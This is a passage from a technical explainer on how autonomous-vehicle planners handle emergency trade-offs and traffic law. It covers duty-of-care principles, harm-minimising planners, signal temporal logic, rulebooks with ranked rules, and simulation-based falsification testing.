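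The harm-minimising planner has no zone, so it must estimate the chance of a head-on crash. Suppose it scores harm from 0 to 1, and gives 0.2 to a pedestrian hit at 5 metres per second and 0.9 to each of the two people in a head-on crash. Staying in lane then has an expected harm of 0.2, while swerving has an expected harm of 1.8 times the probability of a crash. The planner swerves whenever that probability is below 11%. At 120 metres this produces the better result. But it would also swerve at a one-in-ten chance of killing an oncoming driver who had done nothing wrong, to spare a pedestrian an injury they would probably survive. D'Amato and colleagues designed principle 0 to prevent this kind of trade.

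### A scrape or a grave injury

Principle 0 is hardest to defend when the harm to the bystander would be trivial. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) on a road with two lanes in each direction, and a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. With the same delay and braking, the car hits the pedestrian at 11.6 metres per second (26 mph), which could easily kill them. The car could avoid the pedestrian by swerving into the next lane, but it would scrape the side of another car going the same way.

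If the cars have equal mass and touch at a sideways speed of 3 metres per second, the formula in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner gives each a velocity change of 1.5 metres per second. For a 75-kilogram pedestrian hit by a 1.5-tonne car, the change would be 11 metres per second. The harm-minimising planner therefore chooses to scrape the other car. Under principle 0, the car must stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian, because hitting the other car would breach its duty to that car's driver.

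D'Amato and colleagues concede that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome. They argue that the car avoids drawing anyone new into the crash, and that nobody can predict how a collision will turn out. At 45 mph, a scrape might push the other car into a barrier or startle its driver into oncoming traffic. That is a good reason to doubt the planner's estimate of a minor scrape, but the estimate would have to be very wrong before staying in lane became the safer choice.

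Engineers have also tried to make such estimates. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites planners from 2019 to 2022 that minimise injury or collision severity, and one that accounts for how the vehicles move after impact. Human drivers already seem to make this trade-off. According to *SUBMISSION TO NTC*, their emergency manoeuvres often turn a potentially serious injury into minor damage, although the submission also says that no reliable statistics exist.

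An empty parked car is an easier case, but the requirements are inconsistent about it. The general rule forbids the planner from intentionally bringing other "actors and/or objects" into the duty-of-care zone, while the requirements for imminent collisions protect only other actors and road users. An autonomous vehicle therefore couldn't clip a parked car to save a pedestrian's life under the general rule, but apparently could under the collision requirements. Developers who adopt the principles should state that only people count in an emergency.

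### What counts as greater harm

Principle 1 lets the car break the code only if following it would cause greater harm, and D'Amato and colleagues interpret harm as a collision of any severity. This interpretation works when the car can avoid the collision completely, because any collision is worse than none.

The interpretation causes problems when the car can't avoid a collision but can make it less severe. Suppose the pedestrian is 12 metres away and the oncoming lane is empty. If the car brakes in its lane, its front hits the pedestrian at about 8 metres per second. If it swerves over the line, it still hits them, but only with its wing mirror. Both are collisions, so if severity doesn't matter, following the code causes no greater harm than breaking it, and the car has to stay in its lane.

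D'Amato and colleagues can't have intended this. Their first condition covers lessening a collision as well as avoiding it, and step 4 of the planner's list requires the car to lessen the collision. A simple fix would be to let the planner compare severity when the same person is at risk on both paths. It could then choose the glancing blow without weighing one person's life against another's.

The interpretation is also too broad. Hitting an empty cardboard box is a collision with an object, so principle 1, read literally, would let the car cross a double yellow line to avoid the box, even though D'Amato and colleagues introduce the principle as a response to potential human harm. Limiting it to collisions that threaten a person would fix this, provided the car can tell a box from a person. A harm-minimising planner needs neither fix, because it already scores the severity of each collision.

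### When the prediction is wrong

The verdict on the empty road was based on the pedestrian freezing in the middle of the lane. If they instead keep walking left at 1.5 metres per second, they move 1.7 metres into the swerving car's new path by the time it arrives, and it hits them at 13.4 metres per second. If the car had braked in its lane, it would have arrived later and passed behind them.

D'Amato and colleagues require the planner to make reasonable predictions, but they don't say how likely a collision must be before the car breaks the code, or what the planner should do when two predictions are plausible. RSS is more specific about prediction. When it plans an evasive manoeuvre, it assumes that the other road user will keep their current acceleration, or hold their speed once they stop accelerating or braking. This assumption is correct for a pedestrian who keeps walking, but wrong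 for one who sees the car and freezes.

A planner that considers both possibilities would do better. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the pedestrian freezes and a 40% chance that they keep walking, and that being hit at full speed has a harm score of 0.7. Braking in lane hurts them only if they freeze, so its expected harm is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Swerving hurts them only if they keep walking, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the planner should brake.

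A harm-minimising planner would routinely make this calculation. The Ford and Stanford principles could also include it, because both risks it compares are to the same pedestrian.

### When the hazard is not at fault

Suppose a driverless car approaches a pedestrian crossing too fast while someone with the right of way is already crossing. The car has breached its duty of care, but its planner still labels the pedestrian the "imminent hazard".

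D'Amato and colleagues still want the car to swerve if the next lane is empty, but they have no special answer for a collision it can't avoid. Principle 0 protects everyone except the hazard, which here is the pedestrian, so the car would hit the pedestrian. Gerdes's justification, that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who created it, doesn't apply here because the car created the conflict.

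The car could instead put the risk on its own passengers, for example by steering into a concrete barrier at a speed they would probably survive. Gerdes says the car has obligations to its passengers as well as to other road users, but the three zones measure distances only to people and things outside the car. The planner's requirements therefore don't determine how much risk passengers should bear for the car's mistake. The harm-minimising planner would choose the barrier if the expected injuries were lower, regardless of who was to blame.

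The principles also include no rule for choosing between two imminent hazards, such as two pedestrians who step out together when the car can miss only one of them. The planner could choose the path with the lower impact speed, but it would then be comparing harm to different people.

A related problem arises when a vehicle follows too closely. If a motorcyclist is five metres behind when the pedestrian steps out, full braking may cause a second collision. D'Amato and colleagues judge the planner's choices on the assumption that other people act reasonably, and a rider who follows at five metres at this speed is not acting reasonably. They also note that Florida law presumes the rear driver negligent in such a crash, although an unexpected stop by the vehicle in front can rebut the presumption. RSS likewise makes the rear vehicle responsible for the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain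 that if RSS also required the front car to accelerate away from someone approaching fast from behind, the car could have to brake and accelerate at once. The car therefore brakes fully under both approaches, while a harm-minimising planner might brake less to spare the motorcyclist, even though it would then hit the pedestrian harder.

### Other proposals and later work

Direct published criticism of the 2022 principles is hard to find, but some later proposals would let a car depart from the law more readily. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) argue that research has concentrated on rare dilemmas and neglected routine decisions such as how to overtake a cyclist. They want the car's behaviour to follow human reasons, meaning people's values, intentions and expectations. Their framework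 permits justified departures from the law where strict compliance would undermine important values.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes how a planner might do this. The planner normally assigns such a high penalty to areas that traffic rules put off limits that it treats them much like obstacles. When the planned path no longer fits the reasons of the people affected, the system replans and can temporarily lower that penalty. A car stuck behind a slow cyclist might then cross a solid line to pass with plenty of room. Under principle 2A, it would have to wait unless the local code had an exception.

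This flexibility would make the car more useful in everyday traffic, but developers would have to decide how poorly a lawful path must fit those reasons before the car may leave it. Principle 1's requirement of an imminent collision is easier to check and much harder to stretch to cover convenience.

Gerdes has moved towards favouring stricter compliance with traffic law. In their chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, he and Thornton considered a rule that a car must obey traffic laws unless this conflicts with higher rules protecting life, which is close to the order of principles 1 and 2A. They then questioned whether traffic laws belong in such a list at all, given how loosely human drivers treat them. Principle 2A, which Gerdes had co-written by 2022, clearly includes explicit traffic rules.

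Gerdes (2023) later extended the approach beyond emergencies in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, which proposes making the duty of care the main safety goal for the whole design. In his view, society has already answered the question "How safe is safe enough?" through what it requires of human drivers, who must act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their vehicle's speed and motion. He offers a simple model for translating the duty of care into engineering terms, which leaves developers some freedom to differ.

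Ford was using the principles to develop requirements for automated vehicles in January 2023, and Gerdes hoped other companies would adopt them as best practice. But if developers remain free to choose the size of the duty-of-care zone, one company's car could swerve round the pedestrian while another's hit them, even if both followed the same principles. The outcome would depend on whether the zone included the oncoming car 120 metres away.

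## Turning principles into rules a computer can check

A developer who adopts D'Amato and colleagues' principles still has to turn them into rules that a program can check. The program needs a formula for each rule and a way to measure how badly a drive breaks it. It also needs an order of priority for the rules, because in the hardest situations the car can't follow all of them. The developer has to make choices at each step, and some of them change which drives pass.

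### Conditions on a whole drive

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. The quantities might be the car's speed, its distance from the nearest pedestrian or the colour of the next traffic light. A comparison such as "speed < 80" is true at some moments of a drive and false at others. STL has operators that turn such comparisons into conditions on a stretch of time:

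- G, or *always*, means that the condition holds at every moment. A speed limit of 80 km/h becomes G(speed < 80).
- F, or *eventually*, means that it holds at some moment. F(car in destination area) is true if the car arrives.
- U, or *until*, means that one condition holds until another becomes true. (speed < 0.5) U (junction clear) describes a car that waits for the junction to clear.

An interval after the operator sets a time limit, so F[0,3](speed < 0.5) means the car slows almost to a stop within the next three time steps. Engineers can also join conditions with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

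Besides true or false, a formula gives a number called robustness, the margin by which the drive meets or breaks the rule. For "speed < 80", the margin at each moment is 80 minus the speed. The robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest margin in the drive, because one bad moment breaks the rule. For an "eventually" rule it is the largest, because one good moment is enough. If the car's speed at five moments is 62, 74, 78, 85 and 79 km/h, the margins are 18, 6, 2, −5 and 1. The robustness of "always speed < 80" is then −5, which means the car broke the limit by 5 km/h. Without the reading of 85, the robustness would be 1, and the car would have kept the limit.

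When two conditions are joined by "and", the combined margin is the smaller of their two margins, so it can depend on the choice of units. If a car is 2 km/h under the limit and 0.3 metres further from a cyclist than the rule requires, the combined margin is 0.3. If an engineer measures the distance in centimetres, the distance margin becomes 30 and the combined margin becomes 2. Scaling every margin to the same range avoids this, but someone still has to decide how many centimetres are worth 1 km/h.

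The robustness of a speed limit also depends only on the worst moment. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, specified its cars' behaviour. They give other measures for a limit of 45 km/h. A score can record only whether the car exceeded the limit, record how long it did so, or multiply that time by the highest excess. Chang and colleagues square the highest excess. The table applies these measures to two invented drives. In the "burst", the car is above the limit for 2 seconds and reaches 60 km/h. In the "steady" drive, it travels at 50 km/h for a minute.

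| Measure | Burst | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Limit broken (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 |
| Seconds above the limit | 2 | 60 |
| Seconds × highest excess | 30 | 300 |
| Highest excess squared | 225 | 25 |
| STL robustness | −15 | −5 |

The steady drive scores worse on the measures that count time, while the burst scores worse on robustness and the squared excess. A developer who cares most about the energy of a crash would probably choose the squared excess, and one who wants to stop habitual speeding would count time. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robustness measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing.

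### Writing traffic law as formulas

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) translates Chinese traffic law into a language based on STL. Its formulas work on any map because they describe the road from the driver's position, using terms such as "traffic light ahead" instead of naming a particular light.

Article 38 of the Chinese regulations covers traffic lights. When the light is yellow, vehicles that have crossed the stop line can continue. Sun and colleagues turned this into two conditions that must always hold:

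- If the light is yellow and the car has reached the stop line, then F[0,2](speed > 0.5).
- If the light is yellow and the stop line is still ahead, but no more than 3.5 units away, then F[0,3](speed < 0.5).

A car at the line must therefore be moving within two time steps, and a car just short of it must be almost stationary within three. Sun and colleagues had to choose these numbers because the article doesn't specify them, and they let users set their own.

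A car can satisfy the stopping condition and still do something foolish. Suppose the units are metres and seconds, and the light turns yellow when a car doing 50 km/h is 3 metres from the line. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops about two seconds and 14 metres later, inside the junction. This satisfies the condition, but a sensible driver would have kept going.

The translation also turned a permission into an obligation. Under Article 38, vehicles "are allowed to pass" on green. The formula requires a car near the line to be moving within two time steps unless a vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. A car that waits because a queue is blocking the far side of the junction can therefore violate the formula while still complying with Article 38.

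Some of the terms involve legal judgements, such as whether a pedestrian ahead has priority. The software decides this from the pedestrian's position and distance from a crossing. The pedestrian who steps out on the road with the double yellow line, away from any crossing, probably wouldn't have priority under this test.

Sun and colleagues could express 57 of the 60 relevant rules in the regulations. One exception was an instruction to obey ferry staff, which they considered too vague. They could test only 24, mainly because their simulator lacked features such as railway tracks and traffic lights with arrows.

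Later projects have reused this language or tried to automate the translation. *ProbGuard* (2025), a follow-up to LawBreaker, converts LawBreaker's formulas into a monitor that can run while the car is driving. For example, the monitor starts a countdown when the light turns green, resets it if the car moves in time, and reports a violation if it reaches zero. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, in which Manas and colleagues used the language models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to translate traffic rules from German law and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving scenarios from traffic law.

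Someone still has to check that an automatic translation hasn't turned "may" into "must", and the right person might be a lawyer who doesn't know temporal logic. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that question how easily people can interpret STL. They add that in practice experts write the formulas or engineers derive them from data.

### Rulebooks

When a car can't follow every rule, formulas alone don't determine which one it should break. Censi and colleagues address this with a rulebook, a finite set of rules with a preorder that sets their priorities. They define a rule as any function that scores a drive, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. A drive includes the movements of everyone on the road, so a rule can also score what happens to other people.

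A preorder is a ranking with two properties. Every rule ranks at least as high as itself. And if rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A preorder doesn't have to compare every pair, so any two rules are related in one of these ways:

- *Ranked.* One rule has priority, as "no collisions" does over "don't cross a solid line".
- *Equal.* Each rule ranks at least as high as the other. Distance from vehicles on the left and distance from vehicles on the right would usually be equal.
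- *Unranked.* The rulebook puts neither rule above the other and doesn't make them equal.

One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When all the rules form a single ranked list, this means comparing the two drives on the top rule and moving down the list only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then the second.

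If "no collisions" ranks above "don't cross a solid line", the car on the road with the double yellow line swerves round the pedestrian when the oncoming lane is empty, and engineers don't have to write an exception into the rule about lines. Prakken recommends a version in which each rule lists its own exceptions. Engineers would then need an entry for every such conflict, and Halder and colleagues warn that there are often too many combinations to list.

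Leaving rules unranked can be useful. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a stationary vehicle and can stop behind it, squeeze past inside its own lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room. The top rule is to avoid getting blocked, and the bottom one is a preference for short paths. "Keep clear of obstacles" and "stay in lane" are between them, unranked against each other. Under this rulebook, either way of passing is better than stopping, but neither ranks above the other. Censi and colleagues' planner crossed the boundary when they ranked clearance higher and squeezed past when they ranked lane keeping higher. A regulator could publish the rulebook with the two rules unranked and let developers decide.

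A rulebook can also take fault into account. In another experiment, the planner was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. Censi and colleagues had limited its braking, so it could not avoid a collision. With a single collision rule, scored by impact speed, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two, so that avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others. The planner now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side. Principle 0 would lead to the same choice, because the driver in the opposite lane had no part in the conflict.

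nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen ranked groups. They argued that public regulation, not engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

### Priorities or weighted costs

Halder and colleagues call weighting the most common way to set priorities in motion planning. Each rule becomes a penalty with its own weight, and an ordinary optimiser can find the path with the lowest total. This is convenient, but a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a collision.

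Suppose a planner adds 100 points for each metre per second at which the car hits a cyclist, and 1 point for each unit of discomfort. It compares two ways to brake:

| | Impact speed | Discomfort | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0 m/s | 250 | 250 |
| Brake gently | 1 m/s | 120 | 220 |

The planner brakes gently and hits the cyclist. If the developer raises the collision weight to 1,000, the total for gentle braking rises to 1,120 and the planner brakes hard. But if gentle braking would lead to contact at only 0.1 metres per second, its total is 220 again and the planner again chooses it. The new weight also fails on a bus if the planner adds up the discomfort of ten passengers, because the totals are then 2,500 for hard braking and 2,200 for gentle.

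With a strict priority, the planner brakes hard in all of these cases, because comfort affects its choice only when the collision scores are equal. Halder and colleagues note that in general no set of weights can reproduce a strict priority. If collision scores can be arbitrarily small, then under any weights some collision will score low enough for the planner to accept it in exchange for comfort. Weights can match a strict order only under extra assumptions, for example that a rule is either kept or broken, with no degrees of violation.

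Halder and colleagues' planner rounds each rule's score to one of a limited number of levels and combines the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. The planner uses binary, but decimal digits are easier to follow. Suppose the rules, from most to least important, are "no collisions", "stay in lane" and "comfort", and each has ten levels, from 0 to 9. A drive with no collision, a lane violation at level 3 and discomfort at level 7 scores 037. Any drive with a collision at level 1 or higher scores at least 100, so even perfect lane-keeping and comfort can't make up for it. An ordinary optimiser can then minimise this number. The developer has to make sure that rounding never turns a light collision into level 0.

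A rulebook can still use weighted sums. Censi and colleagues let engineers merge rules into one by adding their weighted scores, but only if the rules have equal rank. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner adds up overall risk, inequality and greatest harm, so in effect it treats those principles as equal in rank.

### The rules of ScenicRules

Chang and colleagues wrote their 19 driving objectives as the following rules. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide, given stated assumptions about how each moves.

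| Rule | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Avoid collisions with vulnerable road users (1) and vehicles (2) |
| 3, 4 | Stay within the drivable area (3) and on the correct side of the road (4) |
| 5, 7 | Keep the time to collision with vulnerable road users (5) and vehicles (7) above a threshold |
| 6 | Slow down enough when approaching a vulnerable road user too fast |
| 8, 9 | Keep a minimum distance from vulnerable road users off the road (8) and on it (9) |
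| 10–12 | Keep a minimum distance from vehicles in front (10), on the left (11) and on the right (12) |
| 13 | Keep to the speed limit |
| 14, 15 | Stay in lane (14) and near its centre (15) |
| 16 | Make progress and reach the destination |
| 17–19 | Avoid abrupt changes in acceleration, and strong acceleration along or across the direction of travel |

Each rule has a violation score. For a collision with a pedestrian, the score is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the kinetic energy the pedestrian gains, so a faster impact counts as a worse violation.

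Some scores needed more than the standard STL margin. Chang and colleagues first measured departures from the drivable area by the area of the car outside it. For a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, this is 10 square metres whenever the whole car is outside, whether it is 1 metre from the edge or 20. They therefore added the square of the distance from the edge, which gives scores of 11 at 1 metre and 410 at 20.

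Nineteen rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so Chang and colleagues rank seven groups instead. Every rule in a higher group has priority over every rule in a lower one. As in the puddle example, safety-critical rules come first by default, road compliance rules second, and progress and passenger comfort last. The other three groups come in between, from highest to lowest:

- *Safety-enhancing rules*, which make traffic safer and smoother even when nobody is in immediate danger.
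- *Social interpretability rules*, which make the car easier for others to predict.
- *Precautionary measures*, which reduce risks that might arise later.

Users can change this order to suit the situation. At a busy junction, where hesitation confuses other drivers, they might rank social interpretability higher. If the brakes are performing badly, the car needs more space, so the precautionary and safety-enhancing rules matter more.

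### The error value

Chang and colleagues measure how badly a drive breaks a rulebook with a single number, the error value. It is the sum of the weights of the broken rules, where each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ and m is the number of rules ranked below it.

Their example has four rules. "No collision" is at the top with three rules below it, so its weight is 2³ = 8. The next rule has two below it, so its weight is 2² = 4. The other two rules, including "right clearance", have none below them, so each has a weight of 2⁰ = 1. A drive that breaks "no collision" and "right clearance" has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9, out of a maximum of 14.

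Because the weights are powers of two, breaking one rule always counts for more than breaking all the rules below it combined. Here the weights of the three lower rules add up to 6, which is less than 8. Weights can reproduce the strict order here because the error value records each rule only as kept or broken.

For the same reason, the error value doesn't show how far the car broke a rule. Touching another car's bumper at walking pace and hitting a person at 50 km/h both add 8, and hitting five people adds no more than hitting one. The value doesn't always identify the broken rule, since a 1 could come from either of the two lowest rules. Engineers also can't compare values from different rulebooks, because adding one comfort rule at the bottom doubles the weight of every rule above it.

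Using the error value can create a ranking between rules that the rulebook leaves unranked. Suppose rule A is above rule B, and rule C is unranked against both. A has a weight of 2 and C has a weight of 1, so breaking A counts as worse than breaking C. To compare two drives properly, engineers need both the priorities and the separate violation scores.

### How wording changes the verdict

The principle "stay on the correct side of the road" doesn't specify which part of the car has to be there. Chang and colleagues' default rule tests the car's whole outline. They also tried a version that tests only its centre, and reworded the rules on distance from other vehicles in two ways. For each change, they compared pairs of drives from a public dataset and counted how often the change altered which drive ranked higher under the rulebook and how often it altered which rule decided the comparison.

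| Change in wording | Preferences changed | Deciding rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side: test the car's centre instead of its whole outline | 69 | 171 |
| Distance from vehicles: define front, left and right by where the car is pointing instead of its future path | 23 | 251 |
| Distance from vehicles: add up all shortfalls instead of taking the largest | 6 | 1 |

A car 2 metres wide can have almost a metre of its body over the centre line before its centre crosses. Testing only the car's centre therefore passes many drives that break the default rule, and another rule is then needed to choose between them. The new wording also matched people's stated preferences slightly less often.

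Redefining front, left and right changed few of the preferences between drives, but it often changed which rule decided them. On a bend, a vehicle on the car's future path may be to the left of where the car is pointing, so the old and new definitions can count it under different rules. The same drive may still rank higher, but an engineer who wants to know why the other drive lost would get a different answer and might try to fix the wrong thing.

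Adding up shortfalls made little difference in this dataset, but it could matter elsewhere. Suppose one drive comes 0.6 metres too close to a vehicle once, and another comes 0.1 metres too close at ten moments in a row. The first drive is worse if we compare their largest shortfalls, but the second is worse if we compare their totals, which are 0.6 and 1.0 metres.

One of the comfort rules uses a reasonable formula, but it can give an emergency stop the same score as a gentle one. The formula adds up the size of the car's forward and backward acceleration at every time step. A car travelling at 14 metres per second can stop in 2 seconds by braking at 7 metres per second squared, or in 4 seconds by braking at 3.5. With ten readings a second, both stops add up to 140. The computer has to use the separate rule about changes in acceleration to tell them apart.

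### Planning with ranked rules

A test program can score a drive after it ends, but a planner has to use the ranking of rules to choose a path. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, built a planner that gives up the least important rules first. Any two rules must be either ranked or equal, so for any two drives, either one is better or they tie.

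In one of their examples, "no collision" is at the top, lane keeping and the speed limit are equal in the middle, and comfort is at the bottom. The planner searches in this order and stops when it finds a workable path:

1. Keep every rule.
2. Relax comfort.
3. Relax lane keeping and the speed limit, but keep comfort.
4. Relax comfort, lane keeping and the speed limit together.
5. Relax "no collision", at first alone and then in combination with the others.

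When the planner relaxes a rule, it still tries to break that rule as little as possible. It never relaxes the vehicle's physical limits, such as its maximum braking. Three groups of rules give eight combinations to try, and each extra group doubles the number, so ten groups would give 1,024.

The method works well when slowing down solves the problem. In one simulated scenario, the car could not keep the required distance from both a parked vehicle and a moving one. Those distances grow with speed, so the planner relaxed its lowest-priority rule, a minimum speed, and drove past slowly without breaking any other rule.

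It worked less well when a pedestrian had just got out of a parked vehicle. The planner again relaxed only the minimum speed, and this time the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. Under the ranking, no drive could be better, because the car broke only the lowest-ranked rule. Xiao and colleagues thought stopping might not be desirable, so they had the planner relax lane keeping as well, and the car drove round the vehicle. A planner that treats the centre line as a hard constraint gets stuck behind a double-parked van in much the same way. Here, lane keeping was a rule that could be relaxed, but it ranked above minimum speed.

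Xiao and colleagues also use the planner to grade existing drives. A drive fails if the planner can find a better one. In the same scenario, they graded a drive that went round the parked vehicle and came slightly too close to a moving one. The planner's alternative kept its distance but was much slower. Violation scores run from 0 to 1:

| Rule, from highest to lowest | Graded drive | Planner's alternative |
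|---|---|---|
| Distance from moving vehicles | 0.01 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Minimum speed | 0 | 0.742 |

The graded drive fails because of the 0.01 in the top row. The planner's alternative would be worse by most people's standards, since a score of 0.742 is roughly what a car would get for driving at a quarter of the minimum speed. When rules are strictly ranked, even the smallest gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a drive can also fail because the alternative is only slightly better on the same rule. They suggest giving such drives a "provisional pass" and investigating them further.

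A developer might try to solve this by treating small differences as ties, but that can leave the planner without a best drive. Suppose the car should stay 1 metre from pedestrians, and the planner counts differences of less than 10 centimetres as ties. Drive A keeps the full distance, B falls short by 8 centimetres and C by 16. C is the most comfortable and A the least. The planner ranks B above A, because they tie on distance and B is more comfortable, and it ranks C above B for the same reason. But it ranks A above C, because a difference of 16 centimetres is too large to count as a tie.

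Fixed levels, like those in Halder and colleagues' planner, prevent this circle. If shortfalls below 10 centimetres form one level and shortfalls from 10 to 20 form the next, A and B tie, C is worse than both, and the planner chooses B. But shortfalls of 9.9 and 10.1 centimetres are then in different levels, so a difference of 2 millimetres again outweighs any loss on the lower-ranked rules.

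## Searching for the scenarios in which rules fail

Engineers can use a rulebook to compare any two drives, but they need drives in which the rules conflict. Such conflicts are rare on ordinary trips. Engineers can wait for them to arise on the road or search for them in simulation.

### Why driving more miles is too slow

On the road with the double yellow line, the hard case occurs when a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop while another car is approaching in the other lane. Suppose this happens on average once in 20 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 5 million miles a year, so it would encounter the case about once every four years. Such events happen at random, so the first one could easily take longer. To have a 95% chance of encountering the case at least once, the fleet would have to drive about three times the average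 interval, or 60 million miles, which would take 12 years.

A large taxi service gathers experience faster. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* reports more than 14 million Waymo trips in 2025. If the average trip were five miles long, the fleet would have driven 70 million miles and met the case three or four times. But each encounter covers only one combination of pedestrian distance, speed and gap to the oncoming car, and small changes in these numbers can change what the car should do. Collecting 30 versions would take more than eight years, and the company would have replaced its software many times by then. Each encounter would also put real people in danger.

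Chang and colleagues needed about 20 seconds to simulate and score a drive, so they could run 30 versions in ten minutes.

### The falsification loop

Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the system breaks its rules. A scenario that does this is a counterexample. The search repeats four steps:

1. Take a scenario with adjustable values, such as the pedestrian's distance and the grip of the road, and choose a value for each.
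2. Run the driving software in a simulator and record the drive.
3. Score the recording against the rules.
4. Use the score to choose the next values.

Suppose a car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second, its brakes take effect after 0.3 seconds, and the rule is that it must not hit a pedestrian. The search can vary how far ahead the pedestrian steps out and how hard the car can brake. The margin is the distance left between the car and the pedestrian when the car stops. A negative margin means the car needed that much more room to stop.

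| Run | Pedestrian's distance | Maximum braking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 m | 7 m/s² (dry) | 18.2 m |
| 2 | 25 m | 7 m/s² (dry) | 8.2 m |
| 3 | 25 m | 5 m/s² (wet) | 3.0 m |
| 4 | 21 m | 5 m/s² (wet) | −1.0 m |

The margin shrank when the pedestrian was closer and again when the road was wet, so the search kept both changes and found a collision on the fourth run. With only "pass" or "fail" as results, the first three runs would have looked the same, and the search would have had no basis for choosing which changes to keep. Guiding a search in this way is the main practical use of violation scores and STL robustness in testing.

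A random search can take much longer. If a failure occurs only when three values are each in the worst tenth of their range, one random run in 1,000 will find it. At 20 seconds a run, finding it takes five and a half hours on average.

There are several ways to choose the next values. Sun and colleagues, who built LawBreaker, used a genetic algorithm that started with 20 random scenarios. In each of 20 generations, it kept the scenarios that came closest to breaking a law, swapped some values between them and changed others at random. Chang and colleagues used a multi-armed bandit method, which divides its runs between values that have already produced bad scores and values that it has rarely tried.

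A search for the worst score may keep finding the same failure. Sun and colleagues avoided this by first working out the different ways to break each law. A rule of the form "if A or B, then C" can be broken when A is true without C, or when B is true without C. A car can break their yellow-light rule by hesitating when it has already reached the stop line, or by driving on when it should have stopped. Their program listed 82 such violations and crossed each one off when it found an example, so that the search could concentrate on the rest.

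### Where the scenarios come from

The search can adjust only the values in the scenario that engineers give it. If the scenario has no oncoming lane, no choice of speeds will produce a conflict with an oncoming car.

The simplest way to create scenarios is for an engineer to write them by hand. Sun and colleagues used three such scenarios for their main comparison: a T-junction with traffic lights, a road with slow and stationary vehicles to overtake, and a crossroads. Hand-written scenarios are easy to understand, but they include only situations that somebody thought of.

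Scenic, the language that Chang and colleagues use, lets an engineer describe a family of scenarios in one program. In one of their examples, the tested car approaches a four-way junction. One car comes from the opposite direction and turns right, and another comes from the side, both at 6 to 11 metres per second. A pedestrian crosses 5 to 15 metres ahead at 1 to 3 metres per second. The program doesn't specify which junction on the map to use, so the simulator can pick any that fits. Chang and colleagues also built a generator that writes such programs from a list of road users, their positions and their manoeuvres.

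California publishes reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles, and these can describe situations that engineers might not have imagined. Chang and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph summary of each report they used and gave it to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with a guide to Scenic and a few worked examples. The model wrote a Scenic program recreating the collision in about 30 seconds. Most programs needed only minor corrections, although the model made mistakes with complicated positions and behaviour. Engineers can then vary the speeds and distances in the program to test cases that are worse than the original collision.

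Traffic law can also be turned into tests, as in the system described in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). A language model reads a law, such as one forbidding cars to pass a crosswalk when a pedestrian is there, and lists what must be present at the moment of a violation: a crosswalk, a pedestrian on it and a car moving into it. Further prompts turn this list into simulator settings, including a route that takes the tested car through the crosswalk.

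The model was weakest when a law didn't state exactly who had to be present or what they were doing. It inferred the missing details from context and sometimes added irrelevant road users. Liu and colleagues had ten people from computer science rate its output, and lawyers might have noticed different errors.

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* measured a similar problem by asking a language model which road and traffic conditions each of 310 Chinese legal provisions applied to. Without special training, the model found about 96% of the correct conditions, but only about 19% of its answers were correct. It often matched a provision to junctions or crosswalks merely because the provision mentioned traffic lights. With the paper's own training method, 76% of the model's answers were correct. A wrong match can waste a test or, worse, cause a lawful drive to be counted as a violation.

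### Choosing 100 programs out of 3,232

A generator can write far more programs than engineers can run. With two other vehicles and one pedestrian, Chang and colleagues had 3,232 feasible combinations of manoeuvres and positions, and they wanted 100 that would represent the rest.

Chang and colleagues described each program with seven entries, one for the tested car's manoeuvre and two for each of the other three road users, giving their position and manoeuvre. The distance between two programs is the number of entries that differ. For example, two programs that differ only in whether a car ahead goes straight or turns left have a distance of 1. The order in which a program lists the other road users doesn't matter, so they compared every order and took the smallest distance.

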